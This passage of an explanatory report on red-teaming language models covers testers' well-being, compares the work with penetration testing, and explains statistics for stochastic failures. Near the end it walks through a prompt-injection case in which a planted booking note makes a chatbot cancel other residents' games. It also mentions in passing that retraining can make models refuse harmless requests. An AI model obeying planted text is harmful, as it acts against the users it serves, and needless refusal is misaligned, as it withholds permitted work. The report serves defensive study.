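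Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made the model produce. This is the finding that best supports Pendse and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues don't say how many people told them this. They later presented eleven challenges of the work to 14 people in workshops, and moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least. However, only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester.

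Testers in the survey also spent less time on such content than their colleagues, with a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40. People with more exposure tended to sleep worse, so someone who now red-teams full time may fare worse than the testers of 2023.

Later publications add warnings and some measurements. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) notes that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing output. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used clinical interviews to compare content moderators with technology support and data-labelling workers. It suggests that similar risks "could emerge" in red-teaming, but this is a prediction based on moderators.

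For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many South Koreans look down on. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express prejudice against people like them, and filled in psychological questionnaires before and after.

Participants' distress rose by an average of about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers count as a large effect. Negative feelings increased by a similar amount, and participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less highly of their group. Their personal self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly.

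Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and accepted the insults instead of contesting them. Another found a chatbot's insult hard to dismiss because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". She thought the model had learned what people secretly believed. Yet 14 of the 20 participants said that 45 minutes was too short. One said that the replies had hurt her but that she was proud of a successful attack. Another felt relieved when an attack failed, because the model's response had defended people like her.

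This is good evidence that red-teaming can upset people within an hour. It doesn't show how long the distress lasts, or whether it came from writing the attacks or reading the replies. Researchers could separate these two causes by having one group write attacks and another only read the finished conversations. If Pendse and colleagues are right about active participation, the writers should be more distressed.

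### Protections borrowed from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues match four parts of a tester's work with occupations that have ways of coping with similar demands.

| Part of the work | Comparison | What a tester could do | What an employer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an attacker | Actors | Treat the character as a separate person; use a separate username | Hold group discussions about how the role felt |
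| Anticipating harm | Mental health professionals | See the work as a valuable skill and part of a shared effort | Vary the assignments |
| Documenting the output | Conflict photographers | Learn their own signs of stress and limit exposure | Employ people who know the culture and can spot distress |
| Repeating the process | Content moderators | Shrink images and mute sound | Pay experienced workers to support others; report which safeguards resulted from the tests |

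The comparison with actors is supported by evidence that some who played patients for medical trainees began to have symptoms in daily life like those they portrayed. Performers use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that a professional body for testers could bargain for time for these exercises, as actors' unions bargain over working conditions. Conflict photographers also have rituals, such as imagining bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen.

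The comparison with actors fits some kinds of attack better than others. In Kim and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 participants had the chatbot play a bigot. But 14 also stated a prejudice as if it were true and invited the chatbot to agree, which is closer to acting. One participant felt guilty about inventing experiences for these attacks.

Pendse and colleagues don't test any of these measures on testers. In the research they cite on moderators, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services, but using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress. Counselling may still help, because people probably seek it when they already feel bad.

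Testers also don't always use the support they are offered. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine testers used it, compared with 72% of everyone surveyed. One tester didn't feel affected enough to use it, and another interviewee said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning contractors. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers of red-teaming events who took unused on-call therapists as proof that nobody needed them.

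Some protections change the task itself. One tester in *AURA* liked running prompts from a prepared list because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this". A list reduces the need to imagine an attacker, but gives up some of the creativity that employers want from human testers. Pendse and colleagues warn that automation has a drawback too, because if programs handle the familiar attacks, people may have to produce the rarer and more disturbing material.

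Kim and colleagues screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and excluded seven, warned the rest about the content, and let participants stop at any time with full pay. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards the team offered participants a breathing exercise, a debriefing and information about free counselling. No participant reported sustained distress, although average distress still rose during the task. The study had no comparison group without these precautions, so it's unclear how much they helped.

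### Who gets the disturbing work

Gillespie and colleagues connect testers' well-being to the questions of who decides what counts as harm and who has to do the work. Social media companies at first left judgments about harm to their own employees, who followed rules as rough as "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. AI companies could repeat that mistake if their testers come from similarly narrow backgrounds.

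Testers recruited from the groups that a model might insult can help make attacks realistic, but they also have to read insults about themselves. Kim and colleagues' participants drew on their experience to write attacks, including one based on parents who didn't want a tutor from a regional university. Gillespie and colleagues warn that such recruitment can become exploitative. They also point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task, and that companies increasingly outsource the work to firms, often overseas, whose workers have fewer protections.

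The 17 interviews in China provide examples of unequal treatment, but Ren and colleagues often make general claims from very few accounts.

| Claim | Basis in the interviews |
|---|---|
| Most companies offered no formal psychological support | No count; a quotation from one contractor |
| Colleagues relied on each other or endured it silently | No count; a quotation from one unnamed person |
| Repetitive labelling of harmful material is mentally exhausting | One university researcher |
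| Junior staff and interns did the testing | Two people, each describing one team |
| Managers moved sexual content from men to women | One woman at an e-commerce company |

The contractor said that testers had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". The unnamed person felt partly responsible for colleagues' suffering, which is a possible drawback of peer support. Talking may help one person but burden a listener who also works with disturbing material all day. One of the two accounts of junior staff came from a participant whose entire team was four part-time interns.

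The woman at the e-commerce company said most of the people testing for AI-generated pornography were men when she joined. Men who were uncomfortable with the work moved to other tasks or left. One told her it had affected his sex life, and a manager said it could harm men's health. Managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit, so they gradually gave the work to women. In the passages Ren and colleagues quote, she mentions managers' concern for the men but no concern for the women who replaced them.

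Her account is good evidence that this happened at one company, but not that it is common, and nobody else in the study describes the same change. Ren and colleagues also quote a male researcher who said that people see Western women as more comfortable with sexual content, but it is unclear whether he was dismissing concerns himself or reporting how others did. They write that women, students and recent graduates frequently do red-teaming. Their sample supports this for young people but not for women, since 15 of the 17 participants were men.

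### Why hobbyists enjoyed it

Most of the hobbyists of 2022 said that attacking chatbots was fun. One likely reason is that they chose their own targets, and many chose silly ones. A hobbyist who asks how to raise the dead is unlikely to get a reply that feels like a judgment on his own life. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants also laughed at first, because the chatbot was so blunt, but they stopped finding it funny as the replies became more realistic and personal. They had both reactions in one session, so the difference in reactions can't be due only to the kind of person who volunteers.

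Hobbyists' sessions were also usually short compared with a working week. But distress rose within 45 minutes in South Korea, so even short sessions can cause distress. Long exposure probably matters more for whether distress builds up from one day to the next.

Being able to stop doesn't fully explain the difference either. Kim and colleagues' participants could stop whenever they liked, but only one asked to finish early. For employees, the larger problem may be having to do the work again the next day.

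The researchers also asked different questions. Inie and colleagues asked hobbyists about their purposes, successes and tools. Ren and colleagues asked testers how their employers protected their mental health when they saw harmful content, a question likely to draw complaints from testers whose employers did nothing. People can enjoy an attack and also be upset by it, so each group may have described only part of the experience.

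Snowball sampling may also have missed people who disliked the activity. A hobbyist who felt sick after getting a chatbot to say something vile could have stopped and never posted about it, and the researchers would probably not have found him.

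## How this work differs from conventional security testing

Penetration testers are also paid to act as attackers, but they attack computer systems, usually under an agreement that states what they may test and when they must stop.

### A penetration test from start to finish

UK Government Security's *Penetration testing* defines penetration testing as trying to breach a system's security with the tools and techniques an adversary might use. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares such a test to a health check that finds high blood pressure while a doctor can still treat it.

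Suppose a town council has a website where residents book tennis courts. Residents can see and cancel their own bookings, and staff can see and cancel anyone's. The council hires two penetration testers for a week.

They first agree on the scope, meaning which systems the testers may attack and how. Security testers put this in the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints set before a test starts. The booking site is in scope, but the company that handles card payments is not, unless it agrees too. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, a guide for UK government teams, requires explicit consent from any supplier whose software they want to test. It also says the agreement with outside testers should protect them from liability for disruption and require them to stop at once if they cause any. A manager then authorises the test in writing.

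Testing begins with reconnaissance, which NIST calls "discovery" in its guide to security testing. The testers find out which machines and programs the council runs and check them against databases of known flaws. They may also collect employees' names, and in some tests they search the rubbish for passwords written on paper.

In the next stage, exploitation, the testers try to use the weaknesses they suspect. One of them logs in as a resident and requests somebody else's booking. If the site shows it, the tester has confirmed a flaw that a scanning program could only have reported as possible. A success often leads to more reconnaissance, because the booking may reveal a staff account or another part of the system. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one would alone.

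In their report, the testers explain how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could exploit it. But MHCLG, the UK ministry for housing and local government, tells its teams that the lead tester should raise critical flaws immediately, and it suggests a meeting at the end of each day. The council's staff then rank the problems, fix the important ones and book a retest if they need one. In the retest, a tester requests the other resident's booking again, and the site should now refuse.

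### The people who do it

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports interviews with 12 professional security testers, roughly from Central Europe, which lasted 55 minutes on average. Only people with at least four years' experience in IT security were invited. Nobody could have had four years' experience of attacking ChatGPT in 2022, so comparing these 12 with the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed sets experienced professionals against early practitioners of a new activity. Some of the differences may fade as red-teaming language models matures.

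People who red-team language models have a lot in common with conventional security testers. Happe and Cito describe security testers as fascinated by security and strongly intrinsically motivated, and Inie and colleagues found that red-teamers were motivated by curiosity and fun. Security testers also followed new developments on Twitter, and many learned from hacking contests. Inie and colleagues recruited few women, and Happe and Cito could not find any participants who were not men.

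Eight of the 12 security testers mentioned intuition, which one described as "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". When Happe and Cito asked further, testers attributed it to experience, such as flaws they had exploited or mistakes they had made as programmers. Happe and Cito warn that this experience can mislead testers, because they pay more attention to areas where they have already found flaws and so find more there, while other areas may go unexamined. A chatbot tester who always begins with role play may miss flaws in the same way.

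In the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Daniel Votipka found that experts and non-experts search software for flaws by the same process but differ in the variety of security experience that guides their search. The novices and experts who tried to get ChatGPT to write a fake news story showed a similar pattern.

Security testers need more technical knowledge to start than chatbot testers, who can begin with ordinary language. NIST's minimum for basic scanning includes knowing how networks work and which protocols different operating systems use. Nine of Happe and Cito's participants had both a bachelor's and a master's degree in computing or a related field. Chatbot testing isn't necessarily less skilled, though, since it may require knowledge of another subject, such as election rules.

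Security testers were already using everyday language to persuade before chatbots existed, but their targets were the people who ran the computers. NIST's guide describes testers who phone an employee, pretend to be from the help desk and ask for a password.

### Scope and the two meanings of "red teaming"

Security testers use "red teaming" for one particular kind of job. This table gives typical figures from Happe and Cito's interviews.

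| Type of test | Aim | Testers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Check many machines for known flaws | 1 | 2–4 |
| Penetration test | Examine one target in depth | 1–2 | 5–10 |
| Internal network test | See how far an intruder already inside could get | 1–2 | 7–10 |
| Operational technology test | Test industrial systems without causing an accident | 1–2 | 7–10 |
| Red teaming | Complete one mission while avoiding detection | 3–4 | 30 or more |

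A security red team might be assigned to get into a company's source code, not to find every flaw. It works in secret, partly to see whether the defenders notice and how they respond. Most red teaming of language models is more like the first two rows of the table, because testers want to find many failures and usually don't have to avoid detection. The contractors in China who faced a live blue team did work closer to security red teaming.

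The conventional security testers Happe and Cito interviewed overwhelmingly wanted clients to tell them more about the system beforehand, because it saves time and lets them cover more. One of the researchers interviewed in China, however, warned that testers who know how developers trained a model become predictable. Both can be right. A penetration tester hired for five days has little time to work out what the client could have explained in an hour, while an employee who tests the same chatbot all year has more reason to worry about habit.

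An agreed scope also determines when testers stop. Two of Happe and Cito's participants said that in internal network tests they often get control of the whole network early, note it, and keep attacking until the agreed time runs out. The chatbot hobbyists mostly stopped when the output was good enough, which makes sense for someone who wants a funny story but leaves other weaknesses undiscovered. Web testers also combined free exploration with checklists, while few hobbyists had anything similar.

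### What counts as a flaw

The tennis website has a rule that residents may not see each other's bookings. Happe and Cito's web testers spent most of their time testing rules like this. They got an account in each group of users, then tried to reach one user's data from another user's account. If the client had no written list of who may see what, they inferred the rules from how the site behaved and sometimes had to guess what its owner intended. They could ask the client when in doubt, but tried not to because it took time.

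A chatbot's developer may not have a clear standard for what counts as harmful. One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues thought that being helpful might conflict with being harmless, because anything that helps people do things could harm something, "even if it just helps me like kill roaches in my house". The same insecticide advice could be useful to him and dangerous in a home with a toddler, and the developer can't write an access list that separates the two cases. So testers often have to argue about what counts as harmful while they are testing.

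Many chatbot failures also involve no attacker. Penetration testers look for ways around a system's security features, but a user can ask a chatbot a polite question and get dangerous medical advice without bypassing any.

### What "12% toxic" means

A penetration tester who finds a flaw, such as a way to open somebody else's booking, can usually reproduce it for the client. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce an insult once and a harmless reply the next time. One of Inie and colleagues' participants described people who regenerate a reply many times, get a toxic one 12 times out of 100 and conclude that "the model is 12% toxic". He didn't explain his objection, but the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

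Even for that one prompt, the true rate could be quite different from 12%. If it were 7%, 100 tries would produce 7 toxic replies on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the count varies) of √(100 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 2.6, so 12 would be about two standard deviations above the average. If it were 20%, the average would be 20 and the standard deviation √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so 12 would be two standard deviations below the average. A 95% interval contains the rates for which the observed count is within about two standard deviations of the average, so here it runs from about 7% to 20%.

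This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Regenerated replies to the same text are probably close to independent, as long as the developer doesn't change the model partway through. Replies that continue a conversation after an insult are not independent, because the model builds on what it has already written.

More tries would narrow the interval, to between 11.4% and 12.6% if 1,200 of 10,000 replies were toxic. But the interval would still describe only one prompt. Suppose the tester runs three other prompts 100 times each and gets 0, 3 and 61 toxic replies. The rate for all four prompts is 76 out of 400, or 19%, and replacing any one prompt could change that rate a lot. To estimate how often the model is toxic to its users, the tester would need a sample of what users type, and the estimate still wouldn't apply to an attacker who picks the worst prompt he can find.

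### Why a simple pass or fail is misleading

Suppose a prompt produces restricted output 1% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If one tester tries the prompt once and another tries it 100 times and allows no failures, the first will almost certainly pass the model and the second will probably fail it, without either making a mistake.

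| True failure rate | At least one failure in 100 tries | No failures in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 61% |
| 1% | 63% | 37% |
| 3% | 95% | 5% |

This problem is worst in retests. If a repair does nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, a retest of 100 tries will still find no failures 37% of the time. If the repair halves the rate, the chance of finding none rises only to 61%. So a clean retest can't reliably distinguish a useless repair from one that half works. By the usual 95% standard, 100 clean tries rule out only failure rates above about 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean tries.

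A test plan can allow for this by specifying how many times the tester will run each prompt and what failure rate is acceptable. A 1% rate might be fine for mild rudeness, but it is too high for leaking a password, because an attacker can also run the prompt 100 times.

Conventional tests aren't always repeatable either. NIST's list of common flaws includes race conditions, where an attack works only while a program has special privileges. Happe and Cito's participants described confirming some attacks by measuring how long a server takes to reply, but sometimes the delays vary too much to confirm anything. Still, chance affects only some security tests, whereas chatbot testers have to allow for it in nearly everything they do.

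### What a repair is

A programmer can repair the tennis website by adding a check that each booking belongs to the person requesting it. The check applies to every booking, however the request is worded. Sometimes the whole industry can make such a repair. Several of Happe and Cito's web testers complained that injection attacks, common ten years earlier, had become rare because the standard software for building websites now prevents many of them by default. Several were thinking of moving to another speciality.

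Prompt injection developed from those attacks, but it had no comparable fix when Inie and colleagues did their interviews. One participant called it "currently unfixable". Developers have since added defences, but Gray Swan's contestants were still attacking them in 2026.

Further training usually makes a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations check whether a fix has caused new problems. After the repair to the tennis site, a tester would check that residents can still open their own bookings. The programmer can also look at the code to see what else the change could affect. Someone who has retrained a model can't easily do that, so the retest has to cover many more harmless requests.

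### Tools and teamwork

All 12 security testers used ready-made tools, and three also wrote their own. They were happy with small tools for particular jobs but distrusted any that claimed to do everything. They often ran several tools on the same target because no single tool covered everything.

The testers in China were less satisfied with the tools they had for AI systems. One reason may be that a security scanner can compare a program's version number with a list of known flaws, while a tool for chatbots has to judge what a reply means. Security tools also work poorly when a task depends on meaning. Happe and Cito's participants mostly searched shared folders by hand for sensitive files, because what is sensitive depends on the company. Automated tools were also weak at checking who is allowed to see what.

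Security testers work alone or in small teams. On a long red-team operation, the members learn so much about the target that a newcomer can't easily speed up the work. Security testers share techniques online, but they usually can't post how they recently got into a client's network. Although the chatbot hobbyists also mostly worked alone, they shared their exact prompts with strangers, so a newcomer could start from the latest success.

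### Disclosure and legal protection

*Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells UK government teams to treat test reports as sensitive and share them with the technical staff, the service's owner and the managers who need to understand the risks. If a flaw affects another organisation, the team should inform that organisation's security lead or the National Cyber Security Centre. The hobbyists of 2022 instead posted their findings on Twitter, which gave them to the developers for free but also made them public.

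Permission matters as much as secrecy because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in many countries. Written authorisation therefore protects the tester as well as the client. Typing strange requests into a public chatbot feels less like a break-in, but it may still breach the provider's terms. One dataset maker's lab lost access to OpenAI's models for this reason. Losing access is much milder than being prosecuted, but it can end a project. The legal risk is presumably greater if an attack exposes other people's data.

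*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes borrowing several practices from security. Testers would get rules of engagement, a standard form for reporting flaws, and safe harbour, which is a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Coordination centres would pass reports on to everyone affected, since an attack on one model may also work on another. For example, a company could subscribe to all reports tagged with its model's name, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cybersecurity.

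A standard report form would need extra fields for chatbots, covering the model's version, the number of tries and the number of failures. If a tester reports only that a prompt produced an insult, the developer may try it once, get a polite reply and close the case.

The timing of disclosure is harder to copy. Security researchers often keep a flaw private until the vendor has fixed it. If nobody knows how to fix prompt injection fully, waiting for a fix could mean never telling the public, including people about to build an application that can't be made safe. Disclosure is still difficult in conventional security too. Happe and Cito's participants found that some suppliers of industrial control systems resisted reports of flaws, and one participant worried that people could misuse published information.

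### When a model can act

Red-teaming a language model overlaps more with conventional security testing when the model can take actions as well as generate text. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study imagined an application that controls a robot through English prompts, and a prompt that makes the robot injure somebody's eye.

Suppose the council adds a chatbot to its tennis website that can read and cancel bookings. A resident writes a note on his own booking, telling the chatbot to cancel everyone else's games on Saturday. When a staff member asks for a summary of the weekend's bookings, the chatbot reads the note and cancels the games.

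A chatbot tester would say that the model obeyed text it should have treated as information. A penetration tester would ask why the chatbot could cancel anything when somebody had asked only for a summary. Both flaws are real, but the second is much easier to repair, because the council can require a member of staff to confirm every cancellation. If the model still obeys a planted note once in 100 times, staff will see a request to confirm a cancellation nobody asked for, and the games will go ahead unless someone confirms it without reading it.

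*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends testing agents together with their tools, their users and other agents, because some weaknesses appear only when these interact. NIST gives similar advice about combinations of flaws. AI red-teamers and conventional security testers may also become more alike, if Gray Swan's chief executive is right that attacking agents takes more technical skill.

Limiting what a chatbot can do doesn't improve what it says, though. Even if the council's chatbot couldn't take any actions, it could still tell a resident that the courts are free for pensioners when they aren't.

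### Whether it is a branch of security testing

There is good reason to count AI red teaming as security testing, which has long covered more than computer code. Penetration testers already deceive employees and walk into buildings, and deceiving a chatbot is not very different. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that AI teams should use security's decades of experience, and that much of what people call AI red teaming could be structured and automated with existing frameworks, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. It also likens Inie and colleagues' list of strategies to the way security specialists classify attacks. Most of the hobbyists kept poor records and had no procedure for retesting, and conventional security practice already has remedies for both problems.

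The argument for treating AI red teaming as a separate practice is that it must catch failures security testers don't usually look for. One of Inie and colleagues' participants said that manual AI red teaming is "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming". A network specialist has no special ability to notice that a model is reinforcing a stereotype. If a company treats the whole job as security, it will probably hire people who find leaks but miss a chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups than to others. Even *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* concedes that security methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and have complicated social effects.

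That paper also argues that both fields have made red teaming too narrow. It describes the original practice as a way of questioning plans, and says this should start before anything is built, with questions such as whether a problem needs AI at all. Somebody should ask whether the tennis website needs a chatbot, but two people hired to attack the site would be unlikely to. However, if every critical review counts as red teaming, the public learns very little when an organisation says it has red-teamed its product.

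How red-teaming differs from conventional security testing is easier to determine for a particular failure than for the whole activity. Security testers already have suitable methods and legal agreements for cases where an attacker gets data or control that belongs to someone else. When the model's reply is itself the harm, they can still help by keeping records and retesting, but people who know both the subject and the users have to decide which replies are bad.
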